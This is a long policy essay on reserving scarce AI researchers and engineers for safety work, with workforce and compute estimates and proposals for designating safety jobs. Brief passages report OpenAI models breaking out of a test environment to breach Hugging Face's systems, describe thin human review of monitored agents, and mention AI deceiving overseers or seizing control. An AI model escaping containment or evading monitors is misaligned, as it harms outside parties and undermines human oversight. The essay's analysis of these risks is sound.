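# Reserving Scarce AI Researchers and Engineers for Safety Work

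## The people at issue and the competing demands on them

A handful of companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, build frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The work needs specialists who are in short supply and whom armed forces, government departments, universities and ordinary commercial firms also want. This raises the question of whether companies or governments should hold part of the workforce for safety. Here, a reservation means any rule or commitment that holds people, posts or resources for safety work against other demand. Reservations range from mild, such as a company's promise to keep its safety team at a certain size, to severe, such as a government order that a named engineer may not leave her job.

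The vast majority of American AI security talent works outside government, according to *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a paper by the legal research group LawAI on bringing outside experts into government during an AI emergency. These people work in companies, universities, federally funded research centres and non-profits, or as independent researchers. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI employ hundreds of researchers on safety, security and alignment (making a system pursue the goals its developers intend). The government's teams are typically small and overextended.

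### Four kinds of job

Job titles differ between companies, and one person may do two of these jobs in the same month.

Research scientists form hypotheses about how a model learns or why it misbehaves, choose which experiments justify expensive computing time, and interpret the results. Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) call the judgement of which experiments are worth trying "research taste" in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank.

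Research engineers turn the idea into working code. They write and debug the software behind a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data, and look for ways to make the run faster. In *The AI Talent Surge* (2024), the US government listed AI roles it wanted to fill, including software engineers to build systems that train, test and deploy models. Research engineers at AI developers do similar work.

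Security engineers protect a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which a thief could copy and run. They also build the closed environments where developers test models that might try to get out.

Evaluators measure what a model can do and what it tends to do. Some test for dangerous knowledge. Fist and colleagues cite work in which current models significantly outperformed human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory protocols. Others, such as the Human Influence team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, study when, why and how frontier systems change people's attitudes and behaviour.

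The same person can often do safety, defence or commercial work because the faults to fix are the same. The Federation of American Scientists points out that frontier systems produce convincing falsehoods and that attackers can manipulate them into unintended actions, even as developers push them towards medical diagnosis, financial decisions and military use. An engineer who can stop a model from obeying a malicious instruction buried in a document is useful to a hospital, a bank and an army. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) tells agencies to prioritise research on reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability. It defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives, which is also what alignment researchers at companies study, though whose objectives they are differs. The overlap has limits,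 since a specialist in data-centre security cannot take over a research project on the inner workings of models next month.

Defence and civil departments are already recruiting from this pool. In July 2026 the Pentagon and the federal personnel office launched War Force. *OPM, DOW Launch War Force Recruiting Initiative* (Jamison, 2026) describes it as a drive to recruit hundreds of engineers with expertise in AI, machine learning, automation and data systems. *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks* (Robles, 2026) reports that Tech Force, a two-year civilian counterpart, had taken on about 500 engineers by mid-November. The Pentagon will draw on Tech Force for a new unit that designs long-range targeting and strike processes, according to Defense Daily's *DoD Creates Innovation Cell Focused On Long-Range Kill Chain Solutions*. Engineers who join these programmes are unavailable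 to safety teams for a year or two.

### Safety work and capability work

Safety work is research, engineering, evaluation and security work meant to reduce the harm AI systems may do. Capability work is research and engineering meant to make those systems more capable.

Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, is a fairly clear case of safety work. In 2023 OpenAI used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron, or basic computing unit, in the much smaller GPT-2. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) reports that only 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons received explanations that accounted for at least 80 per cent of what they did. Nobody would do this work to make GPT-2 a better product. Making training faster is a clear case of capability work. Anthropic has long set its models a task of this kind, and Fist and colleagues report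 that the models now significantly outperform people given the same fixed time.

Some projects are both safety and capabilities work. Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and had them propose and test hypotheses. Fist and colleagues put the models' performance improvement at 97 per cent, against 23 per cent for two human researchers given a similar amount of time, five to seven days. Although the subject was safety, a system that can do open-ended safety research can probably do other research too, and Fist and colleagues cite the result as evidence that companies are getting closer to automating AI research in general. Gains in capability that arise as a by-product of safety work are called capability spillover. Because the definitions depend on purpose, an employer can describe a project like this one as either kind of work, and people who agree on the definitions still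 disagree about where the boundary is.

### The argument for reserving people

The basic argument is about externalities, the economist's term for costs and benefits that fall on someone other than the person deciding. A developer pays a safety researcher's whole salary, but if her work prevents an accident, the developer gets only part of the benefit, and much of it goes to everyone else who would have suffered.

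A researcher costs the developer *w*, is worth *b* to it, and is worth *e* to others. The developer hires her only if *b* is greater than *w*, but society gains from hiring her whenever *b* + *e* is greater than *w*. When *b* < *w* < *b* + *e*, she goes unhired even though hiring her would benefit society. For example, using invented figures, a researcher who costs $1 million a year, saves her employer $600,000 and saves outsiders $900,000 would lose the firm $400,000 but bring society a net gain of $500,000.

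In July 2026, two OpenAI models under test broke out of their closed environment and breached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. The incident shows that outsiders can be left to deal with the consequences of a developer's testing, though one incident cannot show that OpenAI employed too few safety staff.

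Competition makes the problem worse, since a developer that moves staff to safety may lose ground to one that does not. Fist and colleagues expect this pressure to grow as rivals automate more of their research, and experts whom Nolan interviewed think no company can credibly slow down alone. The Foundation for American Innovation also blamed a market failure, but a somewhat different one, in which few researchers had unrestricted access to large models and fewer had the computing power to study them. This shortage supports giving outsiders access to models and computers at least as much as it supports reserving staff.

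The strength of the externality argument depends on the size of *e*, which nobody has measured. Developers capture some of the value of safety, because customers pay for reliable systems and breaches are embarrassing, and this is presumably part of why they already employ hundreds of people on it. Even if *e* is large, a government could subsidise safety posts or make developers pay for the harm they cause, and leave the hiring to them. The case for reserving people instead also depends on the claim that money alone will not bring in enough suitable people in time.

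### The argument against

Employers and workers usually know better than officials where a skill is useful. Friedrich Hayek made this argument against central planning in general in the 1940s, and frontier AI looks hard to plan centrally. A manager may know something that an official with a list of job titles does not, such as that only one engineer understands a particular piece of training code. Supporters of intervention concede much of this. Fist and colleagues write that outsiders still poorly understand how a central training technique of recent years affects progress, and that the US government lacks the institutions to keep up with the field or to coordinate a reallocation of resources. The America First Policy Institute, in *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, also says the federal government is short of staff, mandate and technical capacity, though it thinks a small team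 of informed analysts could have foreseen many of the trends that surprised officials.

The knowledge objection does not fully answer the externality argument. An employer can use its local knowledge to judge where an engineer is most useful to the employer, but the externality argument is that this judgment leaves out other people's losses. The objection does weaken the case for any scheme in which officials pick individuals. It applies much less to a subsidy or a minimum share of spending, because the developer still decides who does what, although somebody must then decide what counts as safety.

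The other objection, about liberty, is that people have a claim to choose their work. A researcher who has spent ten years acquiring a skill may prefer medicine or chip design to alignment for reasons that no official is well placed to overrule. Research also depends on effort and ideas that a supervisor cannot see, so an unwilling researcher can obey every instruction and contribute very little. The claim to choose one's work is not absolute, since countries that conscript soldiers have accepted that an emergency can override it. But anyone who wants to direct researchers into jobs has to show that there is a comparable emergency and that milder means have failed. The objection has almost no force against offering researchers higher salaries to do safety work.

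### The ladder of instruments

The available instruments run from promises to orders, and the two objections bite harder further down the list.

| Instrument | How it works | Status for AI safety, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company commitment | A developer promises to keep a given amount of staff time or compute (computing power) on safety work. | Exists, and is voluntary; OpenAI made one about compute in 2023 |
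| Paid recruitment | A government or charity creates safety posts and competes for people to fill them. | Exists |
| Secondment | An employer lends a specialist to another organisation for a fixed time and then takes her back. | Individual arrangements at most |
| Return-of-service obligation | A funder pays for someone's training, and that person owes a set number of years in the field. | No known scheme |
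| Mandated floor | A law sets a minimum share of staff, money or compute that a developer must spend on safety. | Proposed only |
| Military-service exemption | A state with conscription excuses certain specialists so that they stay in civilian work. | No known scheme |
| Labour direction | A government orders a person to take, keep or not leave a given job. | No known scheme |

As of December 2026, no government appears to have adopted a scheme that reserves AI researchers or engineers for safety work. Governments hire them instead. The AI Security Institute recruits researchers and engineers from a wide range of backgrounds, and they are free to decline or leave. Outside safety work, something like secondment exists. *DSIT collaborates with Meta and Anthropic to modernise government services* (Dunton, 2026) describes a $1 million grant from Meta for "AI fellows" who spend a year building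 open-source tools for British public services.

The closest US equivalent is the national reserve of outside AI experts that the White House ordered officials to start setting up in June 2026, but its purpose is national security. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring, in *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, noted that its terms were unexplained and asked whether joining might become an informal expectation of companies that sell to the Pentagon. A voluntary scheme can become less voluntary in this way without a new law. President Trump has also set up a task force on advanced AI, which has 120 days to report. The subjects listed in Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* include cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the cost of excessive regulation, but not reserving staff. The task force's vice chairs include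 the head of the federal personnel office and the Pentagon's research chief, whose organisations run War Force.

The Foundation for American Innovation proposed that the government compel leading AI developers to collaborate on safety and alignment research in a joint project under federal officials. The requirement would have applied to companies, and the proposal gave the government no power to assign individual researchers to jobs.

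### The Institute for Progress proposal

In August 2026, Fist and colleagues published the most developed recent proposal for moving talent. They were responding to "Pacing the Frontier", a statement that more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers had signed in late July. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems build their successors. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and signing did not mean they agreed to let an official choose their next project.

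Fist and colleagues found some empirical support for the claim that companies are close to automating AI research. They thought the claims that this would be dangerous and that pacing is a good response rested on qualitative arguments, which they could not rule out. They therefore proposed a conditional policy, in which analysts would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a developer crossed a threshold, incentives would push talent and compute out of that activity and towards either of two uses. One is applying AI more widely, by running existing models for customers and building new products like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. The other is research that makes further automation safer, by improving the models or by making society more resilient to them.

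They argue that this need not slow innovation overall, and that AI might still improve much faster than it does today. They also fear that if serious harm came first, politicians under pressure might impose something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres.

The proposal would not necessarily reserve people for safety, because a developer could satisfy it by moving every affected researcher into product work. That would be acceptable to Fist and colleagues, who want to draw resources out of the riskiest research and count wider use of AI as a benefit. Someone worried about the size of safety teams would need a further rule about where the researchers go.

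It is also unclear how much moving people would achieve here. Once AI systems run most of a research activity, taking staff away may barely slow it and may remove some of its overseers, so controlling compute looks more effective. The paper cites a simple forecast by METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, in which AI systems take over more than 99 per cent of AI research tasks by 2032. A forecast that far ahead deserves little confidence. But if it is even roughly right, human researchers will be the scarce input for only a few more years, and a policy that relies on training new ones would produce many of them too late.

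Fist and colleagues do not specify a threshold or the form the incentives would take. They also leave open which activities to pace, where the freed resources would do most good, and whether the US government should try to influence that choice at all. They hold that only democratically accountable leaders have the legitimacy to coordinate such a shift, but they think those leaders currently lack the means to do so, and they would start by building that capacity. They recommend at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that evaluates frontier models. With that funding, the Center could place staff inside the developers and contract with them directly, for instance to subsidise compute for alignment teams.

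## Counting the workforce and judging whether safety is short of people

Federal staff working inside a developer could ask how many of its people do safety work. Companies do not publish the number, so outsiders have to estimate it by counting people from public profiles or looking at how a company divides its compute. Neither headcount nor compute share shows a shortage by itself. A shortage depends on whether good projects are being turned away for lack of staff, which may be true of a large team and not of a small one.

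### People at the companies

In March 2026 a Bloomberg Opinion column published a count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies had declined to supply figures, so the columnist asked Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources. Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on making AI safe and trustworthy, 119 of them at Anthropic. They made up about 3.4 per cent of the four companies' combined workforce of more than 11,000.

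Counts based on public profiles can be too low or too high. Many engineers list the title "member of technical staff" without saying what they do, so a search misses some who work full time on safety. Glass.ai tried to allow for this by including people with generic titles who might do safety work. It also included fellows on temporary contracts and participants in bug bounties (schemes that pay outsiders to report faults), some of whom are not employees.

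OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, and again declined to give a better one. xAI did not reply. Anthropic said it embeds safety across all its key teams, and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose day job is reducing risk from advanced AI.

The objection is reasonable. Suppose a company has 100 full-time safety specialists and 1,000 engineers who each spend a tenth of their time on safety. It has the equivalent of 200 full-time safety staff, but a search of profiles would find only 100. However, only the company can say how much time those engineers spend on safety, and it has an incentive to overstate it. Even a large undercount would leave safety staff a small minority. For their true share to reach 10 per cent, Glass.ai must have missed about two in every three safety staff.

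The share also depends on which figure is used for the total workforce. *How much technical talent is there?* (Schons, Bermejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of IT consultancies that also looked at some AI companies in 2025, put Anthropic at 2,000 employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, gives about 5,300 for the end of September 2026, taken from the company's prospectus for selling shares to the public. Glass.ai's 119 people would be 6 per cent of the smaller workforce and 2 per cent of the larger, and the company's size in March was presumably somewhere in between. Both totals include staff such as salespeople and lawyers, so the share of researchers and engineers who work on safety must be higher, but outsiders cannot tell by how much.

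### Compute

Anthropic has published its own figure, which measures compute. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed tracking three things, none of them staff numbers: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people and monitoring systems oversee AI agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little prompting), and where the compute goes.

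Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety during a sample week, from 13 to 20 July 2026. For research that AI agents drove, the share was about 12 per cent.

These percentages depend on how Anthropic labelled each job. According to Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026), safety work included alignment, interpretability and evaluations. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, for Reuters, reports that Anthropic counted jobs serving safety and capability equally as capability. The company therefore calls its figures conservative. Another company could use its chips in the same way, count those jobs as safety, and report a higher share.

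A single week is also a small sample, because large training runs start and stop. If safety jobs use 6 of the 100 units of compute in use and a 40-unit training run ends, the safety share rises from 6 to 10 per cent even though no new safety experiment has started.

Safety's 6 per cent share of compute also doesn't establish its share of staff, which could be much larger, or smaller. Anthropic pointed out, as Infobae notes, that safety research usually needs less compute than training a very large model. A group studying the inner workings of a finished model, for example, could employ many people and use few chips.

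The 6 per cent figure is also a share of research compute only. The economics paper *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73 per cent of compute spending went to something other than serving paying customers. If all of that 73 per cent were research and 6 per cent of it went to safety, safety would receive about 4.4 per cent of the total. Gan's model starts from a similar split, with 50 per cent for capability research, 5 per cent for safety and 45 per cent for customers, but this split is an assumption taken from a scenario, not a measurement.

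A safety team's compute can also grow when its share does not. In Gan's scenario the stock of compute doubles every six months, so a team with a constant 5 per cent has twice as much compute half a year later. A team could even lose share and still have more compute per researcher than before.

### The pool outside the companies

Schons and colleagues, funded by the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, looked at consultancies to find out whether people outside the AI developers could do safety research. They screened 2,121 organisations and kept 403 that offered machine-learning consulting. These firms had about 3.27 million employees, most of them in unrelated work. The median estimate was that 1,121 employees, or about one in 2,900, had machine-learning research skill, with an 80 per cent interval of 252 to 3,165.

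The interval is wide because rare skills are hard to detect from CVs. Two reviewers read 585 LinkedIn profiles and marked each person as skilled or not. The team then built keyword filters and language-model classifiers to reproduce those judgements, and combined their outputs in a statistical model. The final estimator correctly identified 79 per cent of the skilled people and correctly rejected 92.6 per cent of the others.

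Even at those rates, simply adding up the people flagged would produce a useless count. Wrongly flagging 7.4 per cent of 3.27 million employees would yield some 242,000 false positives, against fewer than 900 correct ones if the true number were 1,121. The estimate therefore relies on assumptions about how common the skill is in a consultancy. When the team applied the same assumptions to Anthropic, without language models reading the individual CVs, it found nine skilled people out of 2,000. Schons and colleagues call this implausibly low and warn that estimates for AI developers need different starting assumptions.

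The skilled people are unevenly spread across the firms. The method found none at 126 of them, while 81 had almost four-fifths of the total. Firms with 100 to 999 employees had about as many as the 20 firms with 10,000 or more. Anyone recruiting from this pool would do better to approach particular teams than to sign a general contract with a well-known company.

To check whether promising CVs reflected usable skill, the researchers also ran a work trial in July and August 2025. Eight firms had three days to implement a method that makes a model forget chosen data in stages, and to integrate it into existing evaluation code. Three scored above 90 per cent and earned a recommendation, two earned a conditional recommendation, and three failed.

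That result is encouraging but uncertain. Five of only eight firms passed, which is statistically compatible with a true pass rate anywhere from about 30 to 86 per cent. The firms were also far from a random sample, since the researchers approached 97 companies and only 20 applied. Those that took part presumably assigned good people to the work. The study also had no comparison group from universities or AI developers.

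Even so, the study suggests that capable people do exist outside the frontier companies. The median estimate is three times the number of safety staff that Glass.ai found at the four developers. But these people already have jobs. Smaller firms said they lacked spare capacity, and larger ones wanted contracts above a minimum size.

The available numbers for the whole safety field overlap and leave gaps. Glass.ai covered four companies and left out universities, non-profits and government. Schons and colleagues note that MATS, a programme that trains people for alignment research, has supported several hundred scholars since 2021. That total includes any who have since left the field or joined one of the four companies. Based on these figures, the field probably has between the high hundreds and the low thousands of people, but that is a guess and should not serve as the baseline for a legal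 quota.

### What would count as a shortage

Economists say an occupation is short of workers when employers want to hire more people at current pay than are willing to take the jobs. When a shortage lasts, jobs stay open for months and pay rises faster than in similar work.

Safety research could pass this test and still have too few people from society's point of view. If the externality argument is right, developers never advertise some jobs that would mostly benefit outsiders. Vacancy statistics would leave out those jobs, so they can show that employers are struggling to hire but can't measure the larger shortage.

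Four different inputs could be holding safety research back, and reserving engineers does not help with all of them.

| Scarce input | Signs | What reserving more engineers would do |
|---|---|---|
| Junior researchers | Entry-level posts stay open, starting pay climbs, and few rejected applicants could have done the job. | Help directly, if the engineers can do research |
| Senior research leads | Teams turn away good juniors because nobody can supervise them, and pay for leads climbs faster than pay for juniors. | Little, unless some of the engineers can lead |
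| Funded posts | Employers reject applicants who meet the standard, while pay stays flat and few posts open. | Nothing without money for salaries |
| Compute | Researchers have experiments ready but wait for chips, and projects sit idle. | Lengthen the queue |

A hypothetical example shows why it matters what a safety group is short of. The group has 40 junior researchers and six leads. Each lead can direct five juniors, and each junior needs 100 units of compute, of which the group has 2,500. The leads could direct 30 juniors, but there is only enough compute for 25, so adding ten engineers achieves nothing. If the compute doubles, there are still only enough leads for 30 juniors, and adding ten engineers again achieves nothing. Real research is more flexible, because people can design experiments that use less compute or learn to lead, but the extra engineers would still contribute much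 less than their number suggests.

Glass.ai's count, Anthropic's metrics and the consultancy study offer indirect evidence about each input, but they do not record vacancies, rejected applicants or waiting times for chips.

The evidence on senior leads comes from the work trial, in which Schons and colleagues found that even highly competent consultancies wanted an outside "vision holder", such as a senior alignment researcher, to specify the outcome and take responsibility for the direction of the research. Such firms could supply more people to write and run code but not to decide which code was worth writing, so hiring more of them would put extra demands on the people who can. The finding rests on conversations with a small number of firms, and consultants are used to clients who tell them what they want, so it may apply less to research staff in general.

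A lack of money for posts is unlikely to limit safety hiring at the richest developers. Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi. A thousand extra safety researchers at $1 million each would cost $1 billion a year, less than 1 per cent of those holdings. If Anthropic does not hire them, it either does not expect them to be worth the cost, cannot find them, or has no compute to give them. A university group or a charity, however, could easily have good applicants and no salary to offer.

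Compute is scarce inside Anthropic. The Indian Express, citing Reuters' review of the company's draft prospectus, reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, more than half of its operating expenses. Gan quotes the company's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool", for which demand has historically exceeded capacity. Chips used for safety experiments are therefore unavailable for serving customers or training the next model.

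According to The Indian Express's paraphrase of Anthropic's draft prospectus, safety research competes with model development for finite compute, money and skilled researchers. Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety, and said the returns on its safety investments were unclear. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the passage is poor evidence of how severe the competition is. But it does show that Anthropic counts skilled researchers, as well as compute, among its limited resources.

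Outside the developers, compute looks more like a problem of money and access. Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. It thinks their share may grow much larger within a few years. For now, an independent safety group with enough money could presumably rent chips, but it would still need separate access to the most capable models.

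On this evidence, a general shortage of people who can write machine-learning code is the least well supported of the four. Signs of scarcity are stronger for compute inside the companies and for people who can direct research, but nobody has published the hiring data that would settle the question.

### Whether automation ends the shortage

AI systems now do part of the research themselves, which could make a headcount out of date soon after someone compiles it.

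In the summer of 2025, AI agents were not much of a substitute for people. Schons and colleagues, with help from a member of METR's technical staff, gave the consultancies' trial to agents running on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each model made eight attempts, and all 16 scored between 30 and 40 per cent, below the 50 per cent needed for even a conditional recommendation. Most of the agents wrote a plausible version of the method and a coherent report, but few ran any of the forgetting procedure to completion, and none carried out the follow-up evaluation.

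Less than a year later, in the safety experiment that Fist and colleagues cite, Anthropic's agents far outperformed two human researchers. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that nine agents worked in parallel for a total of about 800 hours, posting their findings to a common forum. The compute cost roughly $18,000, or about $22 an hour. The consultancies that charged for the 2025 trial asked between $45 and $350 an hour.

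The two results concern different tasks, so they do not show a single trend. In the April 2026 experiment, people chose the problem, and a numerical target let an agent try an idea, see the score and try again. The experiment suggests that labour for well-specified safety research is becoming cheap, which would relieve a shortage of junior researchers first. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports similar progress in checking other people's work. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data, AI systems went from about 20 per cent in 2024 to near the top of the scale fifteen months later.

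AI systems that do research still need people to supervise them. In August 2026, Anthropic's Claude models led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, according to Mint. An AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area that Anthropic measured.

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform, nearly six for every employee. A monitoring system flagged roughly 100,000 records of their activity each week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reached a person. That may be sensible triage, since most flagged records are probably harmless. But if Anthropic had people read just 1 per cent of them, the reviewers would have twenty times as much to read. Automation could therefore reduce the need for people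 who run experiments while increasing the need for people who can tell whether an agent has done something wrong.

From August to October 2026, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, using internal data and staff interviews. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier pace, though METR would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI, mainly AI helping researchers. AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions on their own to the most important parts of model training.

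Those figures concern capability, and safety research may not have sped up as much. If it has not, automation makes the shortage worse, because safety staff have to examine new models arriving at twice the rate. Anthropic acknowledged a version of this risk in its public filing of October 2026, warning that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. The company also warned that it could fail to keep key staff.

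How much extra labour would help depends on the other inputs. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an essay about an Anthropic model by the AI safety group Redwood Research, guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic's estimate implied closer to 40 times, which the essay calls far too high.

Suppose that multiplying labour by *L* multiplies progress by *L*^*k*. On Redwood's guess, 5^*k* = 2, so *k* is about 0.43 and doubling labour would speed up progress by about 35 per cent. On Anthropic's estimate, *k* is about 0.19 and the gain is 14 per cent. Doubling the number of staff would probably achieve less than doubling everyone's speed, because larger groups spend more time coordinating. Both estimates are for AI progress as a whole, and safety research may respond differently, particularly where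 it needs less compute. Still, they give reason to doubt that twice as many safety researchers would produce twice as much safety.

Anthropic has also described a future in which AI systems improve themselves without human help and only compute limits the pace. Reserving researchers for safety work would achieve little by then. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company counts whether anyone could solve alignment under those conditions among the things it is least certain about.

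People disagree about how near that point is, and some of the best evidence is secret. Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of the individual bottlenecks. The company plans to give independent evaluators access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, including to internal systems and data. The evaluators could ask how long safety experiments wait for chips and how many safety jobs are unfilled, which would show whether more people would help.

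## Deciding which people and which work to designate

Someone has to decide which jobs are safety jobs before evaluators can count the unfilled ones. Designation is a decision by officials or a company that a person, job, employer or project falls under a reservation.

An engineer at an AI developer might build software to monitor AI agents. The software checks each agent's actions, flags suspicious ones and pauses the agent until a person has reviewed them. It also restarts agents that are stuck or repeating a mistake. The restarts help the company's product finish more tasks, which customers pay for. The engineer might spend 60 per cent of her time on guarding against dangerous behaviour and 40 per cent on reliability, although much of the code serves both purposes.

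### Five units of designation

A rule could attach to the engineer herself, her post, her employer, her project or the papers she publishes.

| Unit | Who decides | Record needed | What it misses | How to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | An agency or professional panel | Degrees, CV, references | Skilled people without the credential, and what anyone does now | Get on the list, then do other work |
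| Post | The employer, within official definitions | Job description, timesheets | Safety work done in ordinary posts | Rewrite the description |
| Employer | A ministry that accredits organisations | Accounts, list of activities, staff list | Safety teams inside companies that do other things | Set up a subsidiary, or hire people on paper |
| Project | A funder, review panel or internal committee | Proposal, budget, compute and time records | Maintenance and unplanned work | Describe the project to suit the panel, or move shared costs into it |
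| Published output | Reviewers or software that sorts papers | Text, authors, affiliations | Secret, unfinished and unpublished work | Add safety vocabulary, or split one result into several papers |

The simplest option is to designate the person. An agency checks an engineer's qualifications once and puts her on a list. If she later moves to a product team, she stays on the list unless someone reviews her work again. This option suits people who are hard to replace individually, such as senior researchers who can direct a project, because their skills go with them when they move.

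When an engineer leaves a designated post, the company has to fill it again. Britain's reserved occupations in the Second World War also attached to jobs. But the employer writes the job description, and the rule has to say how much safety work makes a safety post. If anything over half is enough, a company can give ten engineers 51 per cent safety work each and report ten safety posts, when it has the equivalent of 5.1 full-time safety staff. Counting the share of time each engineer spends on safety solves that problem, but it depends on timesheets that engineers have little reason to fill in carefully.

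Designating whole employers works when the employer is a non-profit that does only safety research, but it works badly for a monitoring engineer whose company also trains models. The agency can't reserve her by accrediting the company without also reserving the people training the next model.

Designating the project requires someone to examine what the software does, but whether the work counts as safety still depends on an accounting convention. Code that serves safety and capabilities equally would count as capability work under Anthropic's convention for compute, and as safety work under the opposite convention. A manager could also charge all the shared code, which is most of the cost, to the safety project, so that the product team pays only for the restart function.

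Published work is the easiest for outsiders to check. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) counted papers that appeared on a company's website or whose first author gave the company as an affiliation. It found 80 on safe AI development and assigned each to the one category that fitted best. This method misses research that a company keeps secret for commercial reasons or never writes up. The monitoring engineer may well publish nothing, since a description of her software would help people trying to evade it.

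Counting papers can also make safety's share of the work look much larger than counting staff does. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) classed 255 of 1,272 company papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, or 20 per cent, as safety and reliability work. Glass.ai's headcount gave a safety share of 3.4 per cent, though it covered different companies, used different definitions and included staff who write no papers in its total. Companies also have more reason to hide capability results than safety results, so a quota based on papers could let a developer comply without moving anyone into safety work.

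For the monitoring engineer, designating the post and keeping a record of her projects probably works best. The number of designated posts determines how many people the company must keep, and the project records show what they are doing. Both depend on the company's own paperwork, so an outsider would have to check a sample of it.

### Why the boundary is hard to draw

*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) gives the simplest definition, which includes any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. The monitoring software meets this definition, and the restart function arguably does too, because an agent that keeps repeating a mistake can delete a customer's files. Almost any reliability work qualifies if its manager describes the harm it prevents.

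The same paper argues that many safety researchers would accept this definition but that the field works with a narrower one, often treating research on some harms from AI as marginal or as something other than safety. An agency that asked established safety researchers to certify projects would therefore get the narrower definition, whatever its rules said. Software that searched for the word "safety" would also miss work that describes the same harm in the language of ethics. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of 69,290 papers at major conferences from 2020 to 2025, treats it as an open question which of the two languages abstracts use to describe harm to people.

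Security staff are another disputed group. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) recommends keeping "safety" for preventing unintended harm and "security" for defending against adversaries, but notes that the *International AI Safety Report* counts protection against malicious use as safety. Under the narrower definition, a safety reservation would exclude engineers who protect model weights from theft. That would be strange, because a stolen model can do all the harm that the safety team was trying to prevent.

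Even "alignment" covers aims that may conflict. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) asks how often methods that reduce hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, also strengthen abilities a model could use to deceive its overseers. Someone who mainly wants sensible, accurate assistants would designate work on these methods as safety, but someone who mainly fears that AI systems will seize control might first want to know how often it strengthens those abilities.

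Even when everyone agrees that a project's purpose is safety, it can cause trouble by also advancing AI capabilities. One respondent in *Expert Survey* (2025), which covered specialists' views on research priorities, worried that work on forecasting new AI abilities could help developers build them and so cancel out the safety benefit.

How much spillover matters depends on where the reserved resources come from. Gan's scenario gives 50 units of compute to capability research, 5 to safety and 45 to customers, and the pace of capability research rises with the square root of the compute it uses. If each unit of safety compute also did half a unit's worth of capability research (an invented figure), capability research would have the equivalent of 50 + 2.5 = 52.5 units.

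If the company moves ten units from customers to safety, the equivalent rises to 57.5 and capability advances about 5 per cent faster. If the units come from capability research instead, the equivalent falls to 47.5 and capability advances about 5 per cent more slowly. Moving an engineer from capability to safety should therefore still slow capability, as long as not all of her new work spills over, but hiring an extra engineer for the same safety job could speed it up.

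Gan also finds that, in the model, committing to a fixed safety share before anyone knows how productive safety research will be has little downside, unless the safety work advances capability. A legislator who sets a floor therefore has good reason to find out which safety projects would substantially advance capability.

### Measuring safety against capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, proposed judging a new method by its measured effects rather than its stated purpose. A researcher measures how much the method improves a safety metric and how much it improves general capability, using a stand-in such as accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test. The method counts as clear safety progress if it shifts the balance between the two toward safety. The most cautious researchers would look for methods that barely affect capability.

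Hendrycks and Mazeika used the example of anomaly detection, which means spotting inputs or behaviour unlike anything a system has seen before. More accurate image models also tended to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could improve the safety score just by building a more accurate model. But some methods improved detection without a matching rise in accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika counted those as differential progress.

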